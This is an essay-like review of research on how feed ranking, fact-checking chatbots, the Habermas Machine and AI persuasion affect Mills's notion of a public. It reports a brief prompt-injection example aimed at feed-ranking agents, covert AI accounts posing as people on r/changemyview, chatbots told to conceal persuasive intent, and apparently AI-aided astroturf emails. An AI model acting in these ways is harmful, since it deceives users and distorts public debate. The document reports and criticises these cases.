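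This matches the August weights, which value a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, whether or not the reply agrees with the post. In Mills's terms, the formula treats a response as a reaction. It doesn't account for Dana's reasons for replying to Bob. Still, a public requires its members to encounter opinions they dislike, and a feed that showed Dana only posts she agreed with would leave her nothing to answer. Conflicting posts become a problem when people who object to them are shown more of them but don't get their objections heard.

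An answer can reach a claim's original audience if it is attached to the claim. X does this with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and that appear beneath a post. X ranks the notes partly by whether reviewers of differing political views approve of them (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*). A note meets Mills's demand for an effective answer better than anything else on the platform. Requiring approval from both sides works for correcting factual errors, but it would probably exclude Ann's view that the councillor is wrong about rents.

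Mills also required that people be able to reply without reprisal, and he presumably meant reprisals the speaker would notice. X can restrict a post without the author noticing. Its safety software attaches labels for spam, abuse and other problems. According to Antipov, a labelled post may stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from recommendations to strangers. The author still sees the post and gets likes from regular readers. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels it has applied to them over the past month.

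### What happened when people switched feeds

Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether ranking changes political opinions. Between July and September 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the study without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it.

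Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest as they were. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
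| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or how much warmer they felt towards their own party than the other.

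The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, 17.1% compared with 14.6%, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Musk may not have caused this tilt, although he had owned the platform for more than six months. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

Switching the algorithm off did not undo its effect, and the researchers point to the accounts people followed as the reason. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed were following a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers calculated that after seven weeks with the algorithm, a person's chronological feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feed of someone who had stayed. Someone who then turned the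 algorithm off would still see those posts, because they came from accounts the user had chosen to follow.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the lasting effect is inferred from two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older, more often had a college education, and used X more for news. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may also differ in traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control. A small sample does not explain the null result, since the comparison for switching the algorithm off included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the comparison for switching it on.

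If the explanation is right, it also accounts for an earlier result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. The experiment could not detect any influence the algorithm had already had, because it only switched the algorithm off, for people who had used it for years and who kept the accounts they followed. Many readers nevertheless took the result as evidence that ranking has little political influence.

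That does not prove that Facebook's ranking ever moved opinion. Facebook and X have different owners, users and amounts of politics, and nobody has run the switching-on experiment at Meta. Some support comes from a study in which people left Facebook entirely in 2018. Leaving also removed the accounts they followed from view, and it reduced polarisation.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, including the number of jokes, the age of the posts and the politics of their authors. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Their browser extension found these posts in X's feed and moved them up or down. About 1,250 Americans used it for ten days during the 2024 election campaign.

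People who saw fewer of these posts came to feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. X's own algorithm made no difference to these feelings in the 2023 experiment. The two findings are compatible, since a ranking that promotes entertainment along with hostile posts may leave feelings unchanged. Together they suggest that a feed's political effect depends on what its operator chooses to promote.

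The experiment is awkward for Mills's criteria because the participants who grew warmer towards their opponents had not argued with any of them. A company could make all its users warmer in the same way, with good intentions and good results, but they would still be receiving an attitude from an institution without being asked. Mills would have called that manipulation if the users did not know about it.

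### Chatbots in the thread

Since 2025, users of X have been able to bring Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, into a discussion by tagging it. Many ask it whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.6 million such requests in English to Grok and a similar account run by Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both chatbots assessed the same post, they agreed only about half the time. In roughly one case in seven, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

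Other people can read a chatbot's reply in a thread, so it lacks the main weakness of a reply in a private conversation. If Ann tags Grok under the councillor's post and then disputes its answer, everyone who opens the thread can follow the exchange. Someone else may supply a source that both missed.

But Grok also takes part in many threads at once, so a fault in the model, or a change xAI makes to its instructions, can affect them all. The low agreement between the two chatbots at least means they don't share all their mistakes.

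Mills distinguished media that enlarge discussion from media that replace it. A chatbot enlarges discussion when it gives evidence that people then argue about, and replaces it when people post the chatbot's verdict to end an argument instead of giving one another reasons. We cannot tell from the number of requests which happens more often.

### Accounts that pose as people

People know that Grok is a program. Other automated accounts conceal that they are programs, which makes it harder for a feed to meet Mills's first two criteria, and counting posts would not reveal the problem.

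Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran such accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion and invite others to change it. Over several months the accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft had reported that the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did.

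A forum where people ask to hear the other side comes closer to Mills's idea of a public than most places online. On one such forum, anyone could speak, and members replied to one another in front of the rest. But one research team secretly ran many accounts there, so it counted as many speakers. Members who replied to these accounts were trying to change opinions that nobody held. Visitors to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, at least know that agents write the posts.

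X tries to suppress such accounts with automatic labels that last 30 days, including one for AI-written replies, which Mick gives as "llm slop", and another for replies that arrive suspiciously fast. The labels can also be applied to real people who are arguing quickly, and they could be applied to users answering someone's reply until X exempted such answers in early December 2026. Large accounts were already exempt, so the risk of a mistaken label had fallen on people with small followings, who had the least chance of being heard.

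### Letting users do the ranking

Several proposals would take the choice of what to show away from the platform. Lazar and colleagues argue that people should have their own AI agents to make that choice. Users would describe in ordinary language what they want from their reading, and the agent would search different sites, judge each item against that description, and put together a single feed. Because a language model can assess a post by reading it, the agent would not need records of what millions of other people clicked on. Users could also inspect and correct the agent's profile of them.

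Middleware, an earlier idea, would have let independent companies rank posts on existing platforms. Lazar and colleagues judge that it has largely stalled because the platforms won't share the behavioural data it needs. They list four obstacles to their own plan: finding candidate posts without a central store of data, keeping computing costs down, representing people's preferences well, and resisting prompt injection. In prompt injection, an author hides instructions in a text for the model that reads it. Bob could use an invisible line in his reply to instruct every agent to put it first.

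Parts of the idea already work. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set weights for values such as tolerance or achievement, and software ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could produce feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by X-style engagement. Anyone with an account on Bluesky, a network that lets outside developers supply feeds, can use MySky. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta designed MySky so that people can see how their feed works and change it.

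Control over one's own feed partly removes the company from between speaker and hearer, but it may not lead people to hear more from those who disagree with them. Epstein warns that ranking by a user's stated values could produce feeds that echo personal tastes, and Mills suspected the same of people's choice of media. Many people may not choose at all. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority use the controls platforms now offer, and an agent that nobody adjusts would run on its developer's default settings. If most agents relied on the same few models, their judgements of what deserves attention might also coincide, as chatbots' errors do.

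User control also helps hearers more than speakers. Ann cannot set Dana's weights, and her reply to the councillor would now have to get past a million private agents instead of a single formula. An agent could help her if users asked it to place the best reply it can find beside every political claim. Dana would then see Ann's figures under the councillor's post, but Ann would reach the councillor's whole audience only if the rest of them asked for the same thing.

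## Discussion between people, with and without a chatbot

Mills's quicker test for a public was whether the media "enlarge and animate" discussion between people or replace it. A chatbot could enlarge discussion if people talked over its answers with friends, or if it carried opinions from one group to another. It could also replace discussion, because people who can ask a chatbot have less need to ask one another.

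Conversations at home and at work leave few records, so most research on whether chatbots replace discussion between people uses websites where people post questions for others to answer. One is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow users posted 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of 76.5%.

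### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Reddit, a site of many thousands of separate forums, seems to have had no such fall. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities (such as law, tax and computer repair) with 90 hobby communities (such as knitting and houseplants). A chatbot can answer a question about tax, but it is a poor substitute for other knitters when someone wants to show a finished jumper. So if people were taking their questions to ChatGPT, posting should have fallen in the advice communities relative to the hobby ones. Anything that affected Reddit as a whole should have affected both.

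The researchers counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and again in the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's launch. They compared the change in the advice communities with the change in the hobby communities. If posts had risen by 10% in the first group and 5% in the second, the estimated effect would have been a rise of about 5%. The actual estimate was a rise of 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. ChatGPT may have made no difference, or a small one in either direction, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

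Other studies, which Ibrahim and Zaki collected, had reached very different estimates.

| Where | Compared with | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Reddit communities for software developers | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
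| 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities in the same months | +5.1%, not clearly different from zero |

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Forums grow and shrink for many reasons, so comparing a forum with its own past can make an old trend look like an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this by repeating their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect was zero. The average result at those dates was close to zero for the advice communities, but not for communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been falling at about the same rate for at least five years, so the drop is not strong evidence that ChatGPT replaced them.

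Earlier trends are unlikely to explain the whole fall on Stack Overflow. If the number of questions had been falling by 18% a year anyway, the site would have lost about a third of them in those 25 months, but it lost three-quarters. Pang and colleagues also mention a moderators' strike in 2023, protests in 2024 over a partnership with OpenAI, and the company's decision to lay off 28% of its staff. They conclude that AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause.

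Stack Overflow has strict rules about what people may ask, so a programmer who fears rejection has a good reason to try a chatbot first. Reddit is more tolerant, and its members often want to hear from someone who has been in the same position. These differences probably matter more than the subject, because Reddit's developer communities showed no fall even though their members also ask about programming.

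The number of posts could stay steady even as human members left if AI wrote many of the new ones. Ibrahim and Zaki used software that estimates how machine-like a text is and found that the share of AI-written posts had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. A difference of about 5 points would have been needed to hide a fall of 8.3%. They found no such rise in the comments under the posts, but this evidence is weaker because the software could not reliably recognise comments written by two of the four models they tried.

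The main comparison covers only the first six months after the launch, when few people used ChatGPT. A longer one, ending in November 2025, shows a rise of 24% in the advice communities. In the meantime, Google had begun to license Reddit's content and to summarise web pages above its search results, so the researchers do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Still, the longer comparison makes a large later decline unlikely.

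### Practical questions and political talk

These studies count mostly practical questions, such as how to fix a program or challenge a parking fine. None of the 151 communities in the Reddit study is a political forum, and none of the studies measures what people say about politics over dinner or at work. In polls, about a fifth of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about candidates, but those people may have talked to their friends just as much, or more.

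Chatbots can probably replace discussion of practical questions more easily than political talk. Someone with a faulty program wants it to run and doesn't much mind who fixes it. People discuss politics partly to learn facts, but also to win others over, to find out where their friends stand, or to enjoy an argument. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that forums with a stronger social side lost less activity after ChatGPT's launch. In their own survey of 217 people, respondents still went to forums with questions that were complex, ambiguous or depended on trust, and many political questions fit these descriptions. But they recruited many respondents through those forums, so people who had stopped using them were less likely to take part.

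A chatbot could also reduce political talk without ending it. A voter who wants to know what a ballot measure would do might once have asked a colleague, and the answer might have started an unplanned argument. To measure this, researchers could give some people a chatbot during a campaign, ask others to do without one, and record whom each group talked to and about what. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion shows that people will use a research chatbot long enough for such a study.

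When a question moves from a forum to a chatbot, other people also lose the chance to read the answers. Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, point out that Stack Overflow shows several answers to a question, with public comments on each, so readers can compare them and see what others object to. A chatbot typically gives one confident answer. Ibrahim and Zaki note that later readers can find the answer to a public question, whereas a private chat helps only the person who asked.

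### Chatbots that lead people to a discussion

Wang and colleagues built a chatbot, ChatCommunity, that directs its users to other people. It answers questions about data science using posts from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work, and shows previews of those posts beside the answer, with each post's author and vote count. In a laboratory study, 28 learners tried it and three alternatives: GPT-4o, a version without the previews, and Kaggle itself. They used the previews to find the posts, and they trusted an answer more when they could see the community behind it.

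The learners read other people's posts, which is not yet discussion. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of participants in online communities are not active contributors. But the design resembles the newspaper Mills hoped for, which would bring the talk of one circle to the attention of another.

Google's search summaries may already have had this effect on a much larger scale. According to research that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, the summaries raised daily comments by 12% in Reddit communities that appear in Google's results, with no detectable change in the number of new posts. If so, the summaries brought more people into discussions that others had started.

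AI has also given people a new subject to discuss. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, analysed about 122,000 conversations about AI from April 2022 to February 2025 in 80 Reddit communities for artists and other creative people. Members mainly taught one another how to use the tools. Discussion of ethics and of what AI could do came in bursts around major events, such as the release of a new model. Members had lively discussions with one another, but when these became political depended largely on news about AI companies.

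### From two steps to one

Whether a medium replaces discussion matters because people's companions affect how they interpret its messages. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld made this the theme of *Personal Influence* (1955). Their theory, the two-step flow of communication, holds that media messages reach most people through "opinion leaders", who follow the media more closely than their friends do. In a later review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz found that further studies had largely confirmed and refined the theory. Gitlin, who criticizes the theory in *Media Sociology*, describes these leaders as selective and partisan, and considers the theory probably the most influential in media research.

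Mills had helped collect the evidence. *Perceptual Revelations* (2006), an article on his relationship with Lazarsfeld, recounts that Lazarsfeld sent him to Decatur, Illinois, in 1945 to run the fieldwork. Opinion in the town seemed to be changing about a plan for a new section of highway, so the staff interviewed 718 women about it, and Mills published the results in the Sunday newspaper, according to Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?*. That August, Mills kept rewriting the questions to follow how opinion spread about the two atomic bombings, the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan, and Japan's surrender. He wrote that he worried about the whole study "flopping because figures can go screwy".

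University of Toronto Press' *When C. Wright Mills Worked for the Culture Industry* (2017) notes that Lazarsfeld salvaged much of the Decatur research for *Personal Influence*, and that Mills later attacked Lazarsfeld's style of research as "abstracted empiricism", too narrow for big questions. Katz and Lazarsfeld used personal influence to explain how messages travel. Mills, writing a year after their book, saw it as what remained of the public, because people who talk to one another can resist a message as well as pass it on.

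The second step may have weakened since. Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argue that communicators in the United States increasingly use data about individuals to reach them directly, without relying on their companions to pass messages on. They say opinion leaders have become more likely to reinforce what people already half believe than to give them a new way of seeing it. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) add that the two-step flow described a society in which many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations. As people leave such groups, they have fewer companions to filter the media for them.

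A chatbot fits the one-step flow in that its answers reach people when they are alone. But the user usually starts the conversation, while Bennett and Manheim had in mind campaigns that choose their targets. A chatbot can also do much of an opinion leader's work. Suppose a shopkeeper follows local news and explains the councillor's rent plan to customers, leaving out what seems unimportant and answering questions about the rest. A chatbot that has searched the news does the same. Information still passes through two steps, from the news to the chatbot and from the chatbot to the user, with software in place of a person.

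The shopkeeper, though, pays rent in the same town and will meet the same customers next week. A customer who makes a good point may change the shopkeeper's mind, and the next customer will then hear a different account of the plan. Chatbot users cannot influence one another through the chatbot in this way. They can pass on what it told them, which makes them opinion leaders. Their friends can question it, as Mills would have wished, but if several friends have consulted the same model, they may be comparing versions of one answer.

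### Private troubles and shared issues

Mills expected discussion to do more than check the media. In a genuine public, he thought, people could turn their personal troubles into issues by recognising that others shared them and that no one could solve them alone. A better application may help one person in a town who cannot find work, but if a quarter of the town cannot find work, the cause lies in the economy and people have to act together. In *The Power Elite* he complained that the media of his time did not help people make this connection. They reported on public affairs but seldom related them to the troubles their audiences felt, and television distracted people with artificial excitements that it resolved before the programme ended.

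A chatbot can do better than television here. A tenant who asks what to do about a 20% rent increase can learn whether the increase is legal, get a letter to the landlord, and read that rents have risen across the city because little has been built. The answer starts from the tenant's own trouble and can lead to its wider causes. This depends partly on what the tenant asks, because a request for a letter may produce a good letter without any explanation of why rents have risen across the city.

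A chatbot is much less likely than a neighbor to tell a tenant that eleven others in the building asked for the same letter that week. Tenants who complained to one another on the stairs would have found out that they shared the problem, and might then have written one letter together. The company that runs the chatbot could count such requests, but each tenant sees only one conversation, so a tenant may understand the housing market better than anyone on the stairs did in 1956 and still not know who else has the problem.

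Researchers disagree about which troubles people will take to a chatbot. Some think people confide more easily in a machine that does not judge them, so the most personal communities should lose members first. Others think people go to these communities for recognition from people who have had the same experience, which a machine cannot supply. In an experiment cited by Ibrahim and Zaki, people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew an AI had written it.

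Ibrahim and Zaki's data include 29 Reddit communities where people seek support over matters such as grief, divorce and addiction. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, posting there fell by an estimated 2% relative to the hobby communities, a change that could easily be due to chance. Before the launch, posting in the support communities had risen relative to the hobby communities by an average of about 11% a year, so the lack of a clear change afterward could still mean that people posted less than they would have without ChatGPT. But the earlier trend varied too much from year to year for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

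### How the Habermas Machine writes a group's opinion

Some systems aim to bring people's opinions together instead of answering each person separately. The best-tested is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher who revived Mills's definition of a public. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It uses two language models, one that writes statements and another that predicts what each person will think of them.

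A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a short opinion in private, usually with reasons. One model reads all the opinions and drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The software then counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election among the drafts.

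The election method favours drafts that are broadly acceptable over those with the most first choices. Suppose the question is rent control and the machine has three drafts: A supports a cap on rents, B opposes one, and C supports a cap that exempts new buildings. The predicted rankings are as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | C | B |
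| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

If only first choices counted, A and B would tie and C would come last. But C wins under this method because three of the five members prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. The method also prevents two nearly identical versions of C from splitting its support.

The members then read the leading drafts and rank them themselves. Each writes a private critique of the winner, which might say, for example, that it ignores tenants in new buildings. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rank these too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

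### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, each of 75 groups had a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The machine's advantage was modest, and because the mediators were amateurs, the experiment does not show how it would compare with a professional.

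Answering back improved the result. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. To check that members weren't simply rewarding the later version, the researchers had some groups compare statements that took account of their critiques with statements that ignored them. Members ranked the responsive ones higher. The critiques particularly helped minorities, who made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A member's objection could therefore change a text that the whole group read, which an objection in a private chat does not do.

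Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, the score rises by 40 points when one member joins the majority, so the average rise is equivalent to one member doing so in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

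The movement somewhat favoured the larger side, with majorities growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and minorities in 20% to 26%. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) notes this drift, which occurred even though the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that statements biased towards the majority had caused it. Members may have found the majority's reasons better, or given way on learning that they were outnumbered.

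The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Groups tended to move in the same direction on several issues. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

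### Whether a summary can replace a discussion

The members of these groups never talked to one another. They wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses the machine as a democratic process, describes it as a very controlled form of deliberation that allows no direct interaction. One could therefore object that the machine replaces the discussion that should have produced the opinions it summarises.

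In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without a group statement, and these groups did not become less divided. The paper's summary describes this as a direct exchange of views, but these people could not reply to one another, and neither could those who saw a group statement. The experiment shows that reading a good joint statement brings people closer than reading five separate opinions does. It leaves open whether five people who spent the same 15 minutes in conversation would have done better or worse.

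The human mediators also read private opinions and wrote a statement. When a human's statement beat the machine's, division within the group fell by a similar amount. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, who consults everyone separately.

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that participants do not interact, and they discuss what participants gain and lose as a result. Because nobody needs to know who holds which view, participants can write what they think without worrying about how the others will react. This suits Mills's condition that people be able to answer without reprisal. But people who never meet have little chance to build trust or sympathy, which they may need when carrying out what they agreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the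 ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises another objection, the scholar Volpe's argument that a machine designed to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Mills's criteria don't require agreement either. A town meeting that ends in a vote of 110 to 90 can be a public if both sides had their say. Tessler and colleagues reply in their first paper that members can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but the second model predicts only how much people will like a draft, and they may prefer a vague statement to one that sets out exactly where they differ.

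The objection is weaker when the machine's statement comes before or during a discussion. Tessler and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts and bring them to the group. The five members could then argue about statement C face to face, after everyone, including those who seldom speak up, had contributed their first thoughts. Used this way, the machine would do what Mills wanted the media to do, though the experiments did not test this use.

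### AI in public consultations

Governments already use simpler systems to consult more people than could fit in a room. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including Polis, where participants submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that appeal to more than one group. Polis's instructions tell participants that they are not replying directly to one another. The lack of direct replies keeps quarrels from taking over, but it also prevents participants from answering back in Mills's sense, since they can reject a statement without giving a reason.

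Goldberg and colleagues concede that such systems usually lack the depth of face-to-face argument. In formal decisions, however, they are normally used alongside meetings in person. Organisers may collect ideas online from thousands of people and pass them to a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen to represent the population, to discuss. The main expense is labour, because analysing a single consultation thoroughly can take dozens of hours. Language models could reduce that work, which is one reason AI researchers have begun to take an interest in consultations.

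Language models can also help people take part in discussion. Sharoff describes iDem, a project funded by the European Union that uses them to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it assessed in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. For example, it rewrote a statistic on life expectancy at birth as a sentence about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. People who can follow the question have a better chance of joining the discussion, so this use adds to the number of people who speak while leaving them to express their own opinions.

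Larger plans would have the Habermas Machine consult whole towns. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues describes a hypothetical consultation of 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. The plan resembles the eighteenth-century picture that Mills started from, except that in his picture people carried opinions from circle to circle and had to defend them at each stop. In the plan, a single system would write all 111 statements, and a resident's point would have to be kept through three rounds of drafting to appear in the last.

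Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for large groups could become short and bland, or include opinions nobody had expressed. Residents could check the statement from their own table against what they had written, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. Checking the final statement would be harder, because no resident could read everything it was based on.

People may also be unwilling to take part. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. They had not seen what such a system could produce, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away at the start, a consultation will miss their opinions, even if everyone else's are handled fairly.

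*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that an AI representative take each person's place in most of the deliberation. It argues that AI can now combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and few have the time. Representatives could let in people whom meetings exclude, such as parents of young children and night-shift workers. But members of the public would no longer discuss the issue with each other. A tenant who received only the outcome would not hear a landlord's reasons for wanting new buildings exempt, or have the chance to change the landlord's mind.

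## From opinion to political action

Suppose the tenants on the stairs discover a shared problem and agree on what they want. Mills's third criterion is whether that opinion can lead to effective action, even against the authorities. Petitions, letters to regulators, opinion polls and official consultations are channels for such action, and language models have begun to affect each of them.

### Signatures without a discussion

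*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. In September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults chatted with a language model for an average of about seven minutes. For most of them, the model argued for signing a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the voting system. A control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

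The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The effects on signing were comparable to, and often larger than, those other researchers had found for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

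The researchers also compared different versions of the chatbot. The versions that changed opinion most did not gain the most signatures, as they should have if people signed because the chatbot had changed their minds. The correlation between the effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinion but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

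These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so they don't show that people sign regardless of what they think. With only eight or fifteen versions, the experiments could also have missed a moderate correlation. But another result also suggests that the chatbots didn't affect signing mainly by changing opinions. They changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but affected signing mainly among people who already supported it.

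This meets Mills's criterion in one respect. Many people agree with a cause but never act on it, and a short conversation gave their opinion an outlet. But Mills presupposed that people would form the opinion in discussion with one another before acting on it. The participants talked only to a program, which mostly prompted them to act on views they already held, and whoever wrote its instructions chose which of those views would get an outlet.

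A petition can misrepresent public opinion if a chatbot encourages only one side to sign. Suppose rival petitions for and against rent control each have 1,000 supporters, a fifth of whom would sign unprompted. If all the supporters on one side talk to a chatbot that raises the share who sign by 19.7 percentage points, that side gets 397 signatures and the other gets 200.

The researchers also instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and told participants about the experiment only afterwards. So during the conversation, the participants were subject to what Mills called manipulation.

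Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers had paid people to take part, as in most of the experiments on opinion. Those who signed agreed to receive emails from the organisation, which might eventually bring them together with other supporters, but the researchers did not follow them long enough to see whether this happened.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, air regulators in Southern California voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, had spent nearly two years preparing the rules and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The district usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. The board rejected the rules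 by seven votes to five.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm that represents the parent company of the region's gas utility.

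The evidence does not fully support the headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, doubts his denial.

Whether the named senders agreed to the emails matters more than what software wrote them. The district's staff contacted 172 of these people, and five replied. Two had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of named senders who had not sent the message could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would mean some 3,000 emails. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another email thanked the district's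 executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

But Clevinger said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, less than 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails, and many of those emails could be genuine.

The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But Klink had an interest in saying so, and also cited opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered without persuading many board members.

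### How officials responded

The district's inquiry was inconclusive. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that staff were considering checking the emails more aggressively and, in the longer term, setting up a secure website for comments. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced that 22 state and local elected officials had asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. ("Astroturf" is fake grassroots support.) No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

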